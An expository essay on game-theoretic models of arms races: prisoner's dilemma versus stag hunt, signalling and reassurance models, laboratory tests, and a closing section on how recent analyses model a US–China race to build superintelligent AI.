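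Adding players makes cooperation harder, partly because it is difficult to punish one cheater without punishing everyone. Under the alliances of 1914, retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all of them. More players also mean a greater chance that one is short-sighted, or too weak at home to carry out a policy of responding in kind. States can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on what counts as cheating. The NATO countries and Japan kept a common list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union, so selling anything else did not call for retaliation.

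Two other essays in the collection apply these conditions to the great powers. Jervis argues that a concert, in which the powers manage their relations jointly, seems to form only after a war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. He asks why the concert that began in 1815 lasted until 1854 while those after the two world wars collapsed. Stephen Van Evera argues that militarism, nationalism and social imperialism undermined all three of Oye's conditions before 1914 by distorting how governing elites saw their own interests and each other.

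### How repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

Suppose two states play the same prisoner's dilemma every year. A state gets 5 if it alone builds arms, 3 if neither builds, 1 if both build and 0 if only the other builds. After each year, the game has a 0.9 chance of continuing for another, so it lasts ten years on average. At the start, each state chooses either to cooperate until betrayed, holding back until the other builds and then building for good, or to always defect.

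If both states cooperate until betrayed, each gets 3 a year for an expected ten years, or 30. A state that always defects against a rival following that policy gets 5 in the first year and then 1 a year for an expected nine more, or 14. Two states that always defect get 10 each. A state that cooperates and is betrayed gets nothing in the first year and an expected 9 after that. The order is 30 > 14 > 10 > 9, so the choice between the two policies is a stag hunt, even though each year on its own is still a prisoner's dilemma. A government should cooperate until betrayed if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than (10 − 9) / ((30 − 14) + (10 − 9)), which is 1/17, or about 5.9%.

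The result depends heavily on how likely the states are to go on dealing with each other.

| Chance of another year | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game between the two policies | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Stag hunt | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 | Stag hunt | 1/17 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 100 | 99 | Stag hunt | 1/197 |

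With these payoffs, the game changes when the chance of another year exceeds 0.5, but the bad equilibrium always remains. If each state is sure the other will always defect, both race for as long as the game lasts.

The low thresholds also assume that a state notices cheating within a year. If a cheat can build alone for five years before the other side responds, the threshold (at a 0.9 chance of another year) rises from 6% to 53%. If it can build alone for seven, cheating is worth almost 31 and cooperating 30, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Inspection can therefore determine which game the states are in, as well as calm their fears.

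A well-known objection is that cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the one before, and so on back to the start. Oye replies that governments don't generally know when their dealings will end. This seems right for most arms races, but less so for a leader in a final term, who, as Oye notes, may care little about what happens afterward.

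If this reasoning is right, an arms race can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in any one year without the wish to exploit keeping it going. Both governments might like to cheat this year but still give that up for a decade of restraint if each thought the other would do the same.

### Eight races that did not end in war

Downs and his co-authors took the dispute to history. They drew their examples from arms races that did not result in war, and they give a list of eight from the political scientist Samuel Huntington:

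- France and England, 1840–1866
- France and Germany, 1874–1894
- England against France and Russia, 1884–1904
- Argentina and Chile, 1890–1902
- England and Germany, 1898–1912
- England and the United States, 1916–1930
- Japan and the United States, 1916–1922
- the United States and the Soviet Union, from 1946

These races count as having ended peacefully partly because of the end dates chosen. England and Germany were at war two years after their race supposedly ended, and Japan attacked the United States less than twenty years after theirs did. Choosing only races that ended peacefully also makes it hard to learn which policies prevented war, because there are no races that ended in war for comparison.

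Downs and colleagues examine how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation can slow an arms race under different preferences. They work out each side's ranking of outcomes separately and then combine the two, so the rivals in a race can want different things. Jervis's stag hunt is one case among several, and it requires both sides to have stag hunt preferences. Mixed preferences matter for arms control because a state with stag hunt preferences that knows its rival has prisoner's dilemma preferences should build in a single play, however much it would like both to stop.

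Unilateral action can mean giving something up. After the London conference arranged Belgium's neutrality, the British foreign minister, Lord Palmerston, wrote that France should see that neutrality as proof of the other powers' peaceful spirit. The Belgian fortresses could no longer be used to attack France close to its capital and on its least protected frontier. In Jervis's terms, the other powers had reduced their own gains from exploitation.

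A state can also buy defences, which Jervis expected to be fairly harmless. Downs and his co-authors show that defences could speed up an arms race. Suppose new defences make each of the rival's weapons 10% less effective, so that it needs about 10% more of them for any given objective. If the extra cost leads the rival to scale back its objectives by 10%, it builds about as many weapons as before. It builds more if it scales them back by only 5%, and fewer if it scales them back by 15%. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how much the rival cares about its objectives.

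In tacit bargaining, a state tries to influence its rival's policy through its actions rather than diplomatic exchanges. Downs and Rocke cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothballing half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and if the Soviets did, the cuts would become permanent. Each step is visible and reversible, so if the Soviets refused, the United States would be exposed only briefly.

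The best-known rule for such bargaining is tit-for-tat, in which a state starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. The 1985 essay includes a simulation of how sensitive the rule is to mistakes. States can misjudge what the rival has done, because intelligence is poor or the rival is hiding something, and they can lose control of their own policy. For instance, arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when cancelling it would match the rival's restraint.

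Under the yearly payoffs above, two states that play tit-for-tat average 3 points a year if neither makes a mistake. If one builds by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5. A second mistake can end the cycle or turn it into a full race. If both err at random, however rarely, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time in a long enough game, and the average falls to 2.25. If they sometimes mistake restraint for a build-up but never the reverse, they end up racing permanently.

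In 1987 Downs and Rocke developed the analysis with their own simulation, in which one state chooses among seven strategies without knowing which of three rivals it faces. One rival matches the state's last move, another keeps building regardless, and the third, more cautious, answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. The best strategy depends on how probable each kind of rival is, so the state must again decide how much confidence it needs. Downs and Rocke also built in a bias in how states judge each other. They remark that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible and a smaller one would be "historically naive". If they are right about the size of the bias, tacit bargaining has very little room for error.

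Negotiation can remove some of these mistakes by defining what counts as cheating and arranging ways to check for it. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a statement of principles for détente, but Oye notes that they disagreed sharply about what would violate it. The naval agreements of 1922 covered things that could be counted, such as ships and fortified islands. But clear terms help only if both sides prefer the agreement to the race, and none of these strategies can create that preference in a Deadlock.

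### What the superpowers said they wanted

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed public declarations from both countries. The results suggested to him that the nuclear arms race was what he called a perceptual dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side most wants mutual disarmament but believes the other most wants to be armed alone. If each side would also rather race than disarm alone, it has the preferences of a stag hunt but believes the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

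This would explain an arms race between two states with no wish to exploit each other. It is also worse than the ordinary stag hunt, in which a hunter doubts that his companion will keep to the hunt but knows that he would prefer to share the stag. Here, each government attributes the other's arms to ambition. It will probably discount friendly statements, since an ambitious rival would make them too.

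The same problem affects the evidence. A senator can safely say that he would most like both sides to disarm, but saying that he would like the United States to have the only nuclear weapons may hurt him politically. Answers from people standing in for Soviet elites are even weaker evidence of what the Politburo wanted. The survey is better evidence for the other half of the claim, that each side thought the worst of its rival, because nobody had much reason to hide that belief.

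In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested experimentally whether the distinction affects behaviour. Subjects faced either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. A status quo strategy sustained competitive behaviour in both, but disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma. This supports the idea that unilateral gestures work when mistaken beliefs are the obstacle, but it cannot show that the superpowers were in that situation. A later article, *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993), still presents the choice between the two models as a question in its title.

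### When a model leaves no room for a stag hunt

Another approach is to work out which game follows from what each state gains and loses at different levels of arms. Lichbach (1990) did this in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, using utility functions from Lewis Richardson's arms race models, which describe the growth of rival arsenals with differential equations. Lichbach set out general restrictions under which such functions produce a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Deadlock or a stag hunt. He then examined two specific versions and found that neither could yield the equilibrium outcome of a stag hunt. One was consistent with the outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, but not with those of Chicken.

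A simpler formula than Lichbach's shows how this can happen. Let x be 1 if a state builds missiles and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the same for its rival. Suppose the state's payoff is

g·x − b·y,

where g is the net benefit of its own missiles and b is the harm from the rival's. If g is positive, the state builds whatever the rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if b is greater than g, because a race then leaves both worse off than restraint, and a Deadlock if b is smaller. If g is negative, the state never builds. No values of g and b give a stag hunt, because the benefit of building is the same whether or not the rival builds.

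To get a stag hunt, the state's missiles have to be worth more when the rival has missiles too. Adding a term for this gives

g·x − b·y + h·x·y.

With g = −1, b = 4 and h = 3, the payoffs are 0 for mutual restraint, −1 for building alone, −2 for a race and −4 for restraint alone. Each is 4 less than in the original missile example. The missiles are worth the money only against an armed rival.

Which game an arms race is may differ from one weapon to another, even between the same two states. A government that wants a missile only because its rival might get one has the preferences of a stag hunter. If it would want the missile anyway, to coerce a neighbour or to please its own air force, it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a Deadlock. Lichbach's result is therefore more a warning about models than a finding about states. In Downs and Rocke's simulation, for example, a state's best increase in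 arms in any one round is the same whatever its rival does, so a single round cannot be a stag hunt.

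## Models and tests of mistrust between states, 2000 to 2026

Wagner, Downs and Lichbach tried to work out which game describes an arms race. The governments in the race have a harder problem, because each knows its own preferences but has to guess whether its rival's are those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Plous's surveys suggested that both superpowers had guessed wrong. Since the late 1990s, game theorists have built this uncertainty into their models.

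*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) describes the now-standard model. A state is either benign, with stag hunt preferences, or hostile, and a hostile state always arms. Each state knows its own type but only the probability that its rival is benign. The political scientist Andrew Kydd calls this probability trust.

Benign states may arm out of fear, so a state's trust that its rival is benign is only an upper limit on how confident it should be in the rival's restraint. The right level of confidence may be much lower. Trust would equal p in the threshold formula if every benign state cooperated.

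### How a few hostile states can make everyone arm

Suppose that 10% of states always arm. Another 20% would rather not arm, but refrain only if they are at least 95% confident that their rival will too. A further 30% need 75% confidence, and the remaining 40% need 50%. Every state knows these figures, but not which group its rival belongs to.

Since 10% of states always arm, no state can be more than 90% confident that another will not arm. States that need 95% confidence to refrain therefore arm too, which raises the share of states arming to 30% and limits confidence to 70%. The states that need 75% then arm, and confidence falls to 40%. Finally, the states that need 50% arm, so every state builds new weapons even though 90% of them wanted a world without any.

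Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general version of this. In their model, both states get 0 if neither builds. A state without new weapons loses d if its rival has them. A state that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains µ if its rival has not built. States with a cost below µ always build, and the rest have stag hunt preferences. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost is c or less. Everyone builds, however small µ is, if

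F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

Suppose a state whose cost of building is c expects every state with a lower cost to build. If it refrains, it expects to lose F(c) × d, which is at least c.

For example, if d is 10, µ is 0.08 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, only 1% of states always build. Fear of them raises the share that builds to 2.2%, fear of this larger group raises it to 3.8%, and after a dozen more steps it reaches 100%.

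The even distribution of costs matters a great deal here, because fear spreads only if there are enough states at each level of reluctance. If nearly all states had a cost close to 5, the hostile 1% would frighten hardly anyone, since a state with that cost builds only if it sees about a 50% chance that its rival will. Fear also doesn't spread if both sides know one state's cost. In the example, a state whose known cost was above about 0.18 could safely refrain from building, and any rival that wasn't hostile could then refrain too. One transparent government might therefore be enough to stop fear from spreading, although proving what it wants is harder than opening its factories to inspection.

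### When talking first can help

The two governments could try to solve this by talking before they decide, but each has a reason to call itself peaceful, because every state, hostile or not, prefers an unarmed rival. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk is informative. In it, the most hostile and the most reluctant states both claim to be doves, while the states in between announce that they are hawks.

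In the example with four groups, the nervous states that need 95% confidence would call themselves hawks. When two hawks meet, both refrain from building, because each knows that a truly hostile state would have claimed to be a dove. When a hawk meets a dove, both build. When two doves meet, each knows that the other is not one of the nervous 20%. Of the remaining 80% of states, seven in eight will refrain, so confidence is 87.5%. That is enough for the states that need 75% or 50%, so the fear does not spread to them. Neither side builds in 53% of pairings, compared with none before.

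Hostile states pose as doves because they want to build against an unarmed rival. The most reluctant states also call themselves doves, because they would end up in more arms races if they called themselves hawks. Nervous states call themselves hawks because they lose little by building and gain certainty about what the other side will do. With Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs, these incentives hold in the example only if the gain from building alone is below about 2% of the harm from being the only one unarmed.

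They show that, in general, if hostile states are rare enough, talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. Talk doesn't guarantee this, because in another equilibrium everyone ignores the messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves nothing, since each side already knows that the other will build weapons.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the messages with historical cases. They read Winston Churchill's proposal to Germany of a "naval holiday" for 1913 as a sincere dovish offer, but Germany took a hawkish stance. In 1935 Hitler signed a treaty limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British fleet, which he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. The cases make the categories plausible, but they are too few to show that nervous states are the ones that talk tough.

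The work above concerns a single decision. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) let states play the same game repeatedly, so that even an aggressive state might hold back for fear of setting off an arms race. He found that adding committed pacifists to this version makes cooperation less likely, because an aggressive state has less retaliation to fear. In the single-play version, adding them only has a calming effect. Balsgaard offers the fear of setting off a race as one reason why far fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than people once predicted.

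### Actions that hostile states would not take

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) studies costly actions instead of words. Its main result is that benign states can reassure each other if they are more willing than hostile ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the model, the states play two rounds, and each sees what the other did in the first before playing the second. The first-round payoffs are α times those of the second round, so the first-round stakes can be smaller or larger.

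Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used the following second-round payoffs in an experiment.

| | CC | DC | DD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Hostile state | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Let t be the level of trust. With these payoffs, a benign state that plays only once cooperates only if t is at least 1/2. Now suppose there are two rounds and only benign states cooperate in the first. Each state then knows the other's type, so two benign states cooperate in the second round and all other pairs defect. This is an equilibrium only if neither type gains by imitating the other.

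A hostile state that defects in the first round gets α/3 more than if it had cooperated, whatever its rival does. But it gives up the chance to fool a benign rival, which would be worth 2/3 in the second round (1 for exploiting the rival instead of 1/3 for a stand-off). It meets a benign rival with probability t, so it defects straight away if

α/3 ≥ t × 2/3, which means α ≥ 2t.

A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α/3 if its rival is benign and loses α/3 if its rival is hostile. With a benign rival it also gains 2/3 in the second round, when they cooperate. It therefore cooperates if

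t × (α/3 + 2/3) ≥ (1 − t) × α/3, which means α × (1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

If t is below 1/2, α can be at most 2t/(1 − 2t). If t is 1/2 or more, there is no upper limit.

| Trust (t) | Lowest α | Highest α |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | no limit |
| 67% | 1.33 | no limit |

Kydd concluded that benign states, however little they trust each other, can always find stakes low enough for a frightened state to risk a friendly gesture but high enough that a hostile state would not make one. This is a reply to offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about one another and that a friendly gesture is either too risky for a frightened state or so safe that a hostile state would make it too. At 5% trust, however, the stakes have to be between 10% and 11% of what comes later, and it is hard to believe that any government could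 measure them so precisely.

The model also qualifies Jervis's advice to proceed in small steps, because a step that a hostile state could take with almost no loss to itself reveals very little about the state that takes it.

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured the West by doing things that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have done. *The End of the Cold War* covers steps including unilateral arms control initiatives, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the announcement of large cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Those cuts made an invasion of Western Europe harder, so they fit the theory well. But a Soviet leader who could no longer afford the army might have made them whatever his aims, which would make them a weaker signal than Kydd's reading implies.

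### Testing reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. They paired the players at random and told each one their own type and the chance (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that the other was benign. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second round. After seeing each other's first move, the players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

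Intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd had argued. When α was 0.2, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign, so cooperation revealed little. When α was 2, the figure was almost 85%, but far fewer benign players dared to cooperate.

Players cooperated much less than the theory predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicted that two benign players would always cooperate in the second round. Across all levels of trust, they did so just over 40% of the time at best, and even at high trust the peak was 54%. At low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time when stakes were between 0.4 and 1, although the theory predicted that they would always cooperate at 0.8 and 1.

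Some of this caution was reasonable. If other benign players are likely to defect, cooperating is riskier than the level of trust suggests. Fear spreads the same way in Baliga and Sjöström's model. But Yoder and Haynes took account of how people actually played, and benign players still defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating would have earned them more. At high trust and an α of 0.6, for instance, cooperating in the first round earned an average of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

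Yoder and Haynes compared the benign players who cooperated with those who defected in conditions where cooperation made sense. The defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators, and their trust rose less after they saw a friendly move. Yoder and Haynes think some people are inclined to assume the worst, and that anarchy doesn't force everyone to.

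It isn't clear how far this applies to governments, which have more expertise than students but also much more to lose. The players also could not talk to each other, so the experiment did not test Baliga and Sjöström's remedy.

The players also saw each other's first moves perfectly, which governments often cannot do. Kydd had concluded from another of his models that tragic spirals between benign states are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this for states that deal with each other repeatedly. If a state misreads a friendly act, and the state that acted doesn't know this, it sees the response as unprovoked aggression. Such conflict can remain quite likely even when misreadings become extremely rare. As an example of two governments reading one event differently, they cite Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the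 US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought it was consistent with the status quo, while China saw a significant escalation.

### Arming without mistrust

In 2018 the political scientist James Fearon argued that anarchy leads to costly arming even when states are certain of each other's intentions, because arms also affect bargaining. A state that would do better in a war can demand more in a peaceful settlement.

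For example, suppose two states dispute a seabed worth 100 and divide it in proportion to their arms. If neither has any, they split it equally and get 50 each. If only one spends 25 on arms, it takes the whole seabed and nets 75, while the other gets nothing. If both spend 25, they split it equally again and net 25 each. This ranking of payoffs, 75 > 50 > 25 > 0, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, although neither state wants a war and neither is hiding anything.

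In such a case, states have nothing to reveal through reassurance. A treaty that limited both sides equally would save each 25, but it would need inspection and some penalty for cheating. How often this matters depends on how much states have to bargain over, and a pair with no serious disputes may still be in a stag hunt. This also suggests that some states counted as hostile in Kydd's model could be ordinary states with a border dispute.

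### The race to build superintelligent AI

The same dispute has reappeared over a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligent AI, which would be far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption behind most arguments for racing, that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack to stop the project, the developer might lose control of the system, and the few people controlling the project might overpower their own country's democracy. They conclude that both states would rather have no system than race for one, which makes the race a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", in which verification "could be far from perfect".

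How imperfect it could be depends on the payoffs. If their example is read to match their text, mutual restraint is worth 10, building alone 2, a race 1 and restraint alone 0. The confidence threshold is then 1/9, or about 11%. But they also imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. In that case the United States builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Adding the risks of war and of lost democracy would lower the 90% threshold, but the gap between 11% and 90% shows how much the conclusion depends on estimates that nobody can check.

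In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the payoffs. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. A country that accelerates alone has an expected gain, g, from a better chance of being first, but if either accelerates, both bear a cost, c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c and a stag hunt if c is larger. In the stag hunt, the threshold for each country's confidence that the other will keep to the normal pace is g/c. This threshold is 80% if the cost is a quarter larger than the gain, and falls to 11% only if the cost is nine times the gain. Even in a stag hunt, they argue, cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks and a way for the countries to verify each other's actions.

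*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives which game rival states face from the harm of losing control, the size of one state's lead, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the game in this model is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, and a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a lead, it may pause while the state behind keeps racing. More trust would not help in that case, because the state behind would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped.

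Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more feasible. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. These are weak signals by Kydd's standard, because a government that intended to race could also attend a summit.

These three analyses assume that both states know the payoffs, so they leave out the uncertainty that Baliga and Sjöström studied. A government that thinks it is very unlikely to lose control of its AI might race whatever its rival did. If other governments can't tell whether they face such a government, they may race too, even if they would all prefer a pause.
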